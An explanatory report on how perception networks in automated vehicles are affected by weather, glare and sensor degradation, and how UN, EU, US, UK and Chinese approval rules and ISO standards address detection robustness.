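# Safety approval of perception networks in automated driving, and the role of robustness to weather and sensor degradation

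## How automated vehicles perceive the road and why weather changes what they see

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. Most rely on perception networks, which are neural networks trained to identify people, vehicles, lanes and free space in data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Engineers fit the network's parameters to labelled examples rather than writing recognition rules by hand, so its accuracy depends on how closely the road ahead resembles those examples. Fog, rain, snow, low sun, darkness and a dirty lens all reduce that resemblance.

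Safety approval is the process by which a manufacturer shows that an automated vehicle is safe enough for the road and, in many countries, an authority agrees. No authority approves the perception network separately from the vehicle, so anyone who builds or checks the safety argument has to trace how weather affects the sensors, the network's output and, in turn, what the vehicle does.

The weather that affects perception is ordinary. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) report in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that precipitation falls 11% of the time on average worldwide. They also describe a driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan that its operators took out of service whenever rain or snow kept the wipers running continuously.

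### Driver assistance and automated driving

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The division between Levels 2 and 3 matters more than the numbers, because the driver remains in charge at Levels 0 to 2, as Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance proper, in which the system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human supervises at all times.

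At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system must perform its own fallback, such as slowing or stopping, when it cannot continue safely. It operates only within its operational design domain, which is the set of road, traffic, weather and light conditions the manufacturer designed it for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

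If a driver-assistance system misses a pedestrian, the driver is supposed to notice her and brake, though that is a lot to ask when the software gives no sign that its view is poor (the issue in a US investigation of Tesla). An automated driving system has no human supervising it, so the vehicle must either detect her or already be going slowly enough to avoid hitting her.

### From a pedestrian to the brakes

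Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h on a clear afternoon. Daylight reflects off her coat into the camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) traces the light's path through the lens and a mosaic of colour filters to an image sensor, whose output goes to a processor that reconstructs colour and evens out bright and dark areas. The lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes, with the round trip taking about a quarter of a microsecond at 40 metres. The radar does something similar with radio waves at 77 to 79 GHz and also measures how fast she is moving towards or away from the car.

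The perception network takes data from one or more sensors and produces candidate boxes, each with a class (such as "person") and a confidence score. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold the engineers chose in advance. Lowering the threshold means fewer real people are missed but more false alarms get through. The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame and estimates where a pedestrian is heading. A planner picks a path and speed that avoid the pedestrian, and a controller turns the plan into steering and brake commands.

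If no box remains, the tracker has nothing to follow and the planner treats that patch of road as free. A single missed frame rarely matters, because the tracker can bridge a short gap, but a longer miss is hazardous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a simulated case of this kind, in which a car approaches a stop sign that is partly hidden by a tree in extreme weather. The perception system gave no reliable input about the sign within the necessary safety margin.

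A late detection can be nearly as bad. If sensing, computing and brake build-up take half a second and the car then brakes firmly at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so 40 metres of warning is plenty. In fog-chamber tests that Zhang and colleagues describe, with visibility down to 17 metres, lidar detected a human figure only from 13 metres, and with very few points on it. At that range the car would still hit the woman at nearly 40 km/h. In thinner fog, with 162 metres of visibility, lidar detected the figure from 47 metres. The car's speed therefore has to depend on the detection distance (the range at which the system reliably recognises a given object under given conditions), and no car should do 50 km/h with 17 metres of visibility.

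### What weather, dirt and age do to each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light, so some of the light from the woman's coat never reaches the camera. Stray light enters the lens in its place, and her outline fades into grey. Fog scatters lidar's light both on the way out and on the way back, and droplets near the car also return echoes of their own. A radar wave at 77 GHz is about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so it passes through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer to that length, so heavy rain weakens radar.

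Zhang and colleagues report that 77 GHz radar loses roughly 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain, and that a common type of lidar loses roughly 35 at comparable visibility. For a pedestrian 100 metres away, the signal travels 200 metres out and back, which leaves about 63% of the radar signal and 20% of the laser signal compared with clear air. They also grade the effects of weather from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detections or outright failure). Grade 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, and grade 4 means errors 30% to 50% of the time.

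| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm/h) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm/h) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 500 m) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dense smoke or mist (under 100 m) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Snow | 2 in the air, 3 on the ground | 5 | 2 |
| Strong light | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt on the sensor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

These grades summarise research on the sensors available around 2021, so they can suggest which sensor to worry about but can't replace measurements of a particular product.

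Much of the harm happens on the sensor's surface. In ordinary rain, drops in the air hardly weaken a lidar beam, but water on the lidar's window can reduce the signal by 25% to 50%. A single drop on a camera lens can spoil the image. Snowflakes melt on the lens and may refreeze into an opaque crust. A thin, even film of dust cut one laser scanner's maximum range by 75%. A car ahead can also throw up powder snow, which leaves gaps in the lidar data in front of and behind the following vehicle, where other traffic is likely to be.

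Glare and darkness both degrade camera images. Low sun saturates the image sensor and hides objects in front of the glare. In darkness, so few photons reach each pixel that random variation in their number appears as grain. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs moving objects. Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so darkness itself does not impair them.

Sensors also degrade gradually. Possenti and colleagues note that a lidar's laser diode emits less power as it ages, which shortens the lidar's range. Camera pixels fail, and a radar's amplifier loses gain. Vibration can shift one sensor relative to another, so that the camera and lidar place the same person in slightly different spots. Temperature also affects measurements, and in one test a change from −20 °C to +60 °C shifted a lidar's distance readings by about a metre.

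Manufacturers fit several kinds of sensor so that one can cover for another, which works only if they do not all fail together. In the taxonomy by Possenti and colleagues, rain, snow and ice, airborne dust, and dirt affect cameras, lidar and radar, while fog affects only cameras and lidar. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes radar as robust but geometrically coarse, so the sensor that still works in fog is also the least able to tell a pedestrian from a signpost.

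*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports that fog and rain have only negligible effects on radar. However, its simulations don't add weather effects to the radar data, because there was no validated model of how radar degrades, so any advantage they show for radar is partly assumed. Water or dirt on the radar's cover does weaken the signal.

### Why a network can fail without warning

Training pushes a network towards correct answers on its training examples but puts no comparable constraint on its answers to other inputs. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates inputs that look different but still show something the network has a label for, such as a pedestrian in fog, from inputs that show an object belonging to none of the network's classes.

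Ideally, the confidence scores would drop along with the accuracy. Engineers call scores calibrated when they match the success rate, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at 5 intensities to the test images of image classifiers and found that accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Correcting the scores on familiar data beforehand did not fix this. In a smaller experiment on digit recognition, most of the methods they tried gave high-confidence answers to images that contained no digits.

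Overconfidence is not inevitable, though. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer and larger image classifiers stay well calibrated even under severe distortion. This is encouraging for classifiers, which must give an answer for every image, but it may not carry over to detectors, which can miss an object by producing no box.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. One of them, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear daylight and 36% at night. Its precision (the share of its "person" boxes that were right) barely changed, from 75% to 74%, and its calibration error across all classes fell slightly. Calibration error can fall even when a detector misses more people, because it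 is averaged only over the boxes the detector produces.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* that nothing at run time shows that a detector has missed an object. They set a YOLO detector's confidence threshold so that it missed no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, it missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to bring night-time misses back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all and still drive.

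The weather that a perception system can handle depends on the particular network it uses. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) compares three detectors on the same roads against the same accuracy requirement. In one night condition, only two of the three meet it.

### Corruptions, real weather, faults and attacks

Real fog does not arrive on request, and researchers often add artificial fog, noise or blur to clear images instead. They call the result a common corruption: a change in an image's appearance that leaves its meaning alone and that nobody crafted to fool a network. Corruption robustness is how well a network keeps its accuracy under such changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average. For a network *f*, an image *x* with the correct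 label *y*, and corruptions *c* from a set *C*:

corruption robustness = average over *c* in *C* of P( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* )

Their definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Their benchmark covers 15 corruption types at five severity levels and weights all the types equally, although they don't occur equally often in any real climate.

Real weather changes the scene as well as the image quality. Rain brings umbrellas, wet asphalt that reflects headlights, and pedestrians who hurry, whereas artificially corrupting a photograph leaves the road dry and the people where they were. The effects of weather are also hard to separate from those of location. Mahin and colleagues attribute their drop in accuracy to the environment alone, but their clear images come from an American dataset and their bad-weather images from a Swiss one. In their results, YOLO11m scores slightly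 higher in fog than in clear weather. The fog is unlikely to have helped, since the foggy set shows different streets and contains only 23 buses.

A cracked lens and a misty morning can both blur the woman's outline, but only the crack is a hardware fault, which a workshop can repair. In the mist, the equipment is intact but its design does not cope with the conditions. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and the mist is the triggering condition that turns it into hazardous behaviour. Possenti and colleagues distinguish hardware faults from functional insufficiencies for safety analysis, although they use "fault" loosely for both.

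With malicious inputs, somebody is looking for the network's weakest point. Hendrycks and Dietterich express this as a minimum where corruption robustness has an average:

adversarial robustness = minimum over small changes *δ* of P( *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* )

A network can do well on average and still fail badly on some inputs. A good score in fog is therefore no evidence that the network will recognize a stop sign that someone has altered with tape, and it may misclassify that sign even on a clear day.

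### What an approval covers

In much of the world, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before it can be sold. This permission is called type approval. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

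Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issues no approvals. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys vehicles from dealers and has independent laboratories test them. A failure can lead to an investigation and a recall.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes safety cases as central to the UN's rules, which set no single performance figure for a vehicle to reach. Robustness measurements serve as evidence for particular steps of the argument.

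Safety approval applies to the vehicle or its driving system. The UN regulation covers the "approval of motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems" (quoted in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A supplier that sells one perception network to two carmakers has no approval to pass on with it. Each carmaker has to show that its own vehicle is safe, given that vehicle's sensors, speeds and weather limits.

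## Finding the approval rules that apply and what they say about weather

Who judges a carmaker's perception system, and under which rules, depends on where the vehicle will be sold and whether a driver supervises it. The same network could be used in a car that lets its driver look away on a German motorway, a driverless shuttle on a fixed route in Lyon and a robotaxi in Phoenix, but each vehicle falls under different rules.

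The rules are most lenient for driver assistance. The introduction to the UN regulation on these systems, available on EUR-Lex (the EU's online law database), accepts that a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", because the driver stays in control throughout. A manufacturer of an automated driving system cannot rely on that justification. The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

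| Rule | Who decides | Main evidence | Weather and light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Safety case, audits, tests | Manufacturer describes the limits; system must detect relevant objects | Objection period runs to the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Each country under its own law | As above | As above | Established June 2026; binding only where a country adopts it |
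| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | National approval authority | Documents, audits, listed scenarios, tests | System must recognise rain, snow, fog and light level | In force; amended March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | National approval authority | Fixed requirements, tests, audits | Minimum detection range for each speed | In force |
| US federal standards | Manufacturer certifies, NHTSA enforces | Fixed tests, none specific to automated driving | Pedestrian braking in daylight and darkness | Braking rule issued 2024; carmakers went to court |
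| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Secretary of State for Transport | Test of safe and legal self-driving | Authorisation for stated locations and circumstances | Law passed; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Chinese authorities | Mandatory national standard | Rules for a minimum-risk stop | New types from July 2027 |

### The two UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) passed two texts with the same technical core because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, explains that these parties recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement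 that also includes the United States, China and Canada. GTR 26 is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the text on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A party can also accept the text but decline to apply it from that date. GTR 26 passed faster. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list 12 parties voting for it on 24 June, including the United States, China and the EU, and three abstaining.

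Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety management system is the set of responsibilities, procedures and audits a company uses to control safety from design to scrapping. An auditor examining perception might ask who decides that a network is ready for rain, who is told when a fleet vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, and whether that person can stop a software release.

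The safety case has to be specific to the vehicle. A manufacturer might claim that its shuttle stops for pedestrians in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. The argument would be that the shuttle detects them at a certain distance and always drives slowly enough to stop within that distance. The evidence would be measured detection distances, braking tests, and an analysis of what happens in heavier rain. Engineering standards from ISO and UL guide how companies build such arguments, but the UN texts largely let manufacturers choose their claims.

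Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. According to Sidley, the authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests, and manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand the tools' limits. A fog simulator that has not been compared with real fog would probably not count as credible. Once the vehicles are on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report safety-relevant events.

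Two duties bear directly on weather. The manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including weather and lighting, and the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant" to driving. Neither duty sets a numerical threshold. Detecting a pedestrian at 30 metres in rain may be enough for a shuttle at 20 km/h but far too late for a car at 80 km/h. Sidley's quotation comes from the January 2026 draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) summarises the last edits before adoption. These dealt with numbering, brackets, fallback and data recording, so the adopted text very probably keeps the same wording for the detection duty.

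Regulators have not fully settled what counts as relevant. An annex to Regulation 185 lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Some delegates wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records another proposal, under which the system itself would always be responsible for detecting priority vehicles such as ambulances. The proposal would delete examples that let a remote operator intervene instead. A manufacturer whose microphones and cameras struggle to detect a siren and blue lights in heavy rain could then no longer rely on a remote operator to intervene.

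UN News (2026) reports that the general benchmark for automated driving is to match or exceed the performance of a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark is useful in bad weather because a careful driver slows down in fog. A manufacturer can't defend a collision at 50 km/h by showing that no human could have seen the pedestrian in time at that speed, if a careful human would have been driving at 20 km/h.

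WP.29's experts have written a guidance document to help authorities apply these rules, covering topics including operational design domains, safety cases and confirmatory tests. It sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The guidance adds no obligations. A version went to WP.29 in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date. If both timetables hold, Regulation 185 will have been in force for about two months before its official guidance is adopted.

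In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Each authority has to devise its own checks for those requirements, and these could reasonably differ. Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because the country that grants an approval may have milder winters than the countries that must accept it. In answer to a Swiss question, the UK also confirmed that the regulation's competence requirements for authorities apply only to the one granting the approval.

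Two other papers from October 2026 concern which parts of the software an approval can cover. In one, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency raised the idea of approving a driving system as a "separate technical unit", as authorities already do with some vehicle parts. A supplier could then use one approval with several carmakers. The approval would still cover the whole driving system, not just its perception network, and the UK and the agency expect difficulty in dividing requirements and legal responsibility between supplier and carmaker. In the other paper, Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Such a model may produce no list of detected objects to inspect, so it is harder to show whether a car braked late because it failed to detect a pedestrian or because it detected her but mispredicted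 her path.

### What EU law requires in rain, fog and low sun

The EU set its own rules before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. National authorities grant the approvals. The whole-vehicle rules have so far limited these vehicles to small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type per year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that cap, starting with automated parking, but leaves the 2022 regulation's weather provisions unchanged.

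Those provisions begin with definitions. "Operational safety" means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any fault. The definition mentions missed detections and disturbances from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, so it covers functional insufficiencies like the one in the misty morning example. "Critical scenarios" include "heavy rain or low sunlight glaring cameras", and the system has to cope with every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario in its operational design domain. A manufacturer that includes winter afternoons in that domain therefore has to deal with low sun.

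Under point 1.2 of Annex II, which contains the working requirements, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, including environmental conditions, for example by driving more slowly in rain or snow. Point 3.1 adds a separate perception task. The system must recognise the conditions of its operational design domain, including precipitation, time of day, light intensity, and fog or mist. It must notice when a condition no longer holds, anticipate leaving the domain, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop at the boundary.

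A shuttle needs to recognise a fog bank before entering it, because once inside it may not detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop. Under the regulation, braking in such a stop should not exceed 4 metres per second squared, barring severe failures. At that limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes 24 metres, plus the distance travelled during any reaction time. In the densest fog-chamber test that Zhang and colleagues described, lidar detected a human figure only at 13 metres.

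Point 3.1.4 lets the manufacturer set the limits. The rules specify no minimum fog density or rainfall, and a manufacturer may exclude fog from its domain altogether. The vehicle must still recognise fog to stay out of it. A narrow domain therefore reduces what the pedestrian detector must achieve, but the manufacturer also needs evidence that the vehicle can judge the weather.

Annex III does contain numbers. When a vehicle or cyclist cuts in, or a pedestrian steps into the lane, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

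*t* = *v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the relative speed, *β* the maximum braking, *ρ* the time needed to start braking and *τ* the time for the brakes to build up. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, the values are 6 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a relative speed of 40 km/h this gives 1.18 seconds, or about 13 metres. With standing passengers and a vehicle cutting in, the assumed braking falls to 2.4 metres per second squared, and the time more than doubles to 2.47 seconds.

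The regulation adds that these requirements "shall be met independently of environmental conditions". Taken literally, this is very demanding, because a car on packed snow can't brake at 6 metres per second squared. Slowing down does not solve the problem, since the time the regulation allows shrinks with the speed. The manufacturer would have to have the car steer round the obstacle, exclude slippery roads, or use a clause that permits other parameters if the manufacturer documents them and shows that the risk stays reasonable.

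Another condition is that the road user must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The regulation does not specify whether a cyclist coming out of fog counts as "visible" before the system could detect her, so an assessor will want the manufacturer's interpretation in writing.

In the same annex, the gaps for turning and crossing at junctions apply on dry roads in proper condition. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. This provision specifies no light level or rainfall, so it covers the woman in the dark coat at night as well as at noon, if the operational design domain includes night. When something hides the pedestrian, the system must cut the impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

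Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A note gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. A company running 1,500 shuttles for 4,000 hours a year each would log 6 million hours a year. It would need about 30 million hours without a death, or five years of the whole fleet's operation, to show with 95% confidence from driving alone that its system meets the figure. No company can do that before approval, so manufacturers have to rely on indirect evidence such as detection distances.

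An overall death rate can also hide a high rate in bad weather. If a fleet spent 1% of its time in fog, it could have 2 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour there, 40 times its rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in clear air, and still average about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is below the indicative limit. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk partly guards against this, because it compares the system with manual driving in comparable "situations". An assessor could reasonably ask for separate fog figures.

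Point 7.2 requires the manufacturer to have processes for keeping the system safe over its life, and specifically mentions sensor wear. The manufacturer also reports the uncertainty of the test results on the application form. The authority then checks the file through targeted spot checks and its own tests. If it is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety.

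The 2026 parking rules are detailed but still leave much to the discretion of the manufacturer and the approval authority. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" around the car, behind curves and on ramps. The manufacturer specifies this object, which is the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so any objection that the manufacturer has chosen an unrealistically large child as the smallest object would have to come from the authority.

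The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) affects vehicle approval only indirectly. It sets requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy and robustness, but Article 2(2) exempts AI in products under the vehicle type-approval laws from most of them, so a carmaker needs no separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector. Articles 107 and 109 amend the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules on AI safety components. The 2022 regulation is the kind of rule Article 109 covers, so the AI Act's robustness requirements would apply to a perception network through a future amendment to that regulation.

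### Lane keeping without supervision

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on motorway-type roads and the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. The system does the whole driving task while it is active, so Inside Global Tech is wrong to group it with driver assistance. The regulation is also the clearest example of a rule that sets numerical requirements for perception. Its first version, in force since 2021, limited the system to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h if the sensors can detect far enough ahead.

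| Maximum speed (km/h) | Minimum forward detection range (m) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 46 |
| 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 110 | 110 |
| 120 | 130 |
| 130 | 150 |

The manufacturer declares a detection range, and the testing body verifies that the car detects a road user at that distance or further. The minimum ranges leave a modest margin over the stopping distance. With half a second's delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 127 metres from 130 km/h. If a wet or cold road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 130 km/h takes 181 metres, which is longer than the minimum range.

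Regulation 157 allows for conditions in which sensors can't reach these ranges. The system must detect such conditions and compensate, for instance by slowing down, refusing to activate or handing control back to the driver. The manufacturer has to describe these strategies, and the authority assesses them. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing won't bring the sensors below the minimum over the vehicle's life.

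A car relying only on the lidar from the fog-chamber tests, which detected the human figure at 47 metres in the thinner fog, would just meet the range required for 60 km/h but fall short of that for 90 km/h. The track tests need only take place in conditions in which the system allows activation, so a testing body can confirm the declared range on a dry, bright day. Evidence of the range in drizzle would then have to come from the manufacturer's documents and any further tests the authority requests.

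WP.29's working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments to the regulation in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists their subjects as safety management and the use of the system in several territories, neither of which concerns the detection ranges.

### The United States

Manufacturers also self-certify automated vehicles, but no federal standard sets performance requirements for the driving system itself. States decide whether and how these vehicles may operate on their roads. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

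NHTSA can order a recall for any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the behaviour in question. A network that consistently misses pedestrians in low sun could qualify, and the agency's Tesla investigation concerns reduced visibility. To find such defects, NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes involving automated and Level 2 systems. In 2026 it asked to renew this reporting scheme for three years with lighter requirements.

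FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, is the only federal standard that tests perception of pedestrians. It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. The agency runs its tests on a track with a dummy, in daylight and in darkness with the headlamps on, but not in rain or when fog affects visibility. If dirt or another obstruction on a sensor stops the system from meeting the requirements, the vehicle must alert the driver with a warning light.

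FMVSS 127 as issued gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Anyone planning a vehicle around the standard should first check the compliance date in the current federal code.

NHTSA also consulted on the draft global regulation in January. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were feasible and beneficial, whether they conflicted with US standards, how they might affect innovation, and what data supported or challenged them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports (2026) were among those that replied. In June, the United States voted for GTR 26. The vote commits it to start a domestic process but not to adopt the text, and Sidley thinks it "almost certainly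 will not" write the text into US regulations.

The influence may come through voluntary guidance instead. At the end of July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its guidance for automated driving. The consultation runs until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management, the capabilities a driving system should have, and testing methods. A US manufacturer may end up writing much the same safety case as a European one, but no authority would have to read it before launch.

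### Great Britain and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation scheme for Great Britain. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally, without anyone monitoring it, in stated locations and circumstances. Any weather limits would be part of those circumstances. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on secondary legislation. In 2025 the government was aiming for full operation in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

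China has gone further towards detailed national rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a Level 3 driver does not take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Sensors blinded by snow would make that lane change hard to perform safely, and manufacturers have to plan for this. China's representative told WP.29's working party in January 2026 that the national rules would build on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

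### Safety cases against fixed tests

The carmakers' international association, OICA, and the European suppliers' association, CLEPA, favour the safety-case approach. They told WP.29 in June that it ensures high safety while leaving room for innovation. Their support is unsurprising, since the approach lets manufacturers set their own tests, but there is also a good technical argument for it. Because systems differ so much in what they can handle, a fixed test in fog with 50 metres of visibility would be irrelevant to a shuttle that stops when visibility falls to 100 metres, and far too easy for a lorry whose maker claims it can drive in any conditions. Engineers could also tune a network to the details of a known test, such as the test dummy's clothing, without making it any better at detecting people.

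Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American alliance of insurers and consumer and safety groups, takes the opposite view. Its *AV Tenets* (2020) call for minimum performance standards, including a "vision test" for driverless cars like the eye test for human drivers. The argument for a fixed test is that anyone can repeat it, compare two vehicles and see which one failed. With a safety case, the manufacturer chooses the claims and gathers the evidence, and a much smaller team at the authority has to find what is missing. US law also tends to favour fixed tests. Sidley notes that federal safety standards have to be specific and objective, and a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" is hard to define that way.

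The UK's finding about requirements without assessment provisions strengthens the argument for fixed tests, because the value of a safety case depends on the authority knowing what to ask. But the existing tests are weakest on bad weather. Tests have to be repeatable and rain is not, so FMVSS 127 avoids rain and fog, and a testing body can confirm the ranges in Regulation 157 in good weather. Whether approval uses fixed tests or a safety case, the authority relies on the manufacturer's argument for most bad weather.

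Combining fixed tests with a safety case looks better than using either alone, and the EU rules and Regulation 157 already do this to some extent. Darkness is easy to reproduce on a track, and fog chambers can hold visibility at a chosen level. A short set of fixed detection tests in those conditions would give every authority a minimum standard, while the safety case would cover snow, spray, dirt and other conditions that are hard to standardise. WP.29's experts have listed testing for the second phase of their work, which runs to at least 2028.

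## Using the engineering standards for perception that works as designed but not well enough

For most bad weather, approval depends on the manufacturer's safety argument, and engineering standards supply much of the method for writing it. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers vehicle components that use AI. ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 cover the safety case for the whole automated vehicle.

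A single failure can show how the standards fit together. A woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb with the low sun behind her. Glare saturates the camera image around her, the perception network produces no bounding box for her above the confidence threshold, and the driverless car does not brake. Technicians later find that the lens is clean, the image sensor is working and the software is running as designed.

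### Malfunctions and integrity levels

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers faults such as a loose connector that blanks the camera or a programming error that drops every tenth frame. The missed detection in low sun is outside its scope because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO 2022, introduction to ISO 21448).

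Engineers who apply ISO 26262 begin with a hazard analysis. They rate how severe the harm could be (S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (E1 to E4) and how hard the hazard is to control (C0 to C3). The ratings give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the conversion table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety process. A driverless city car whose camera fails in front of a pedestrian would probably score S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D.

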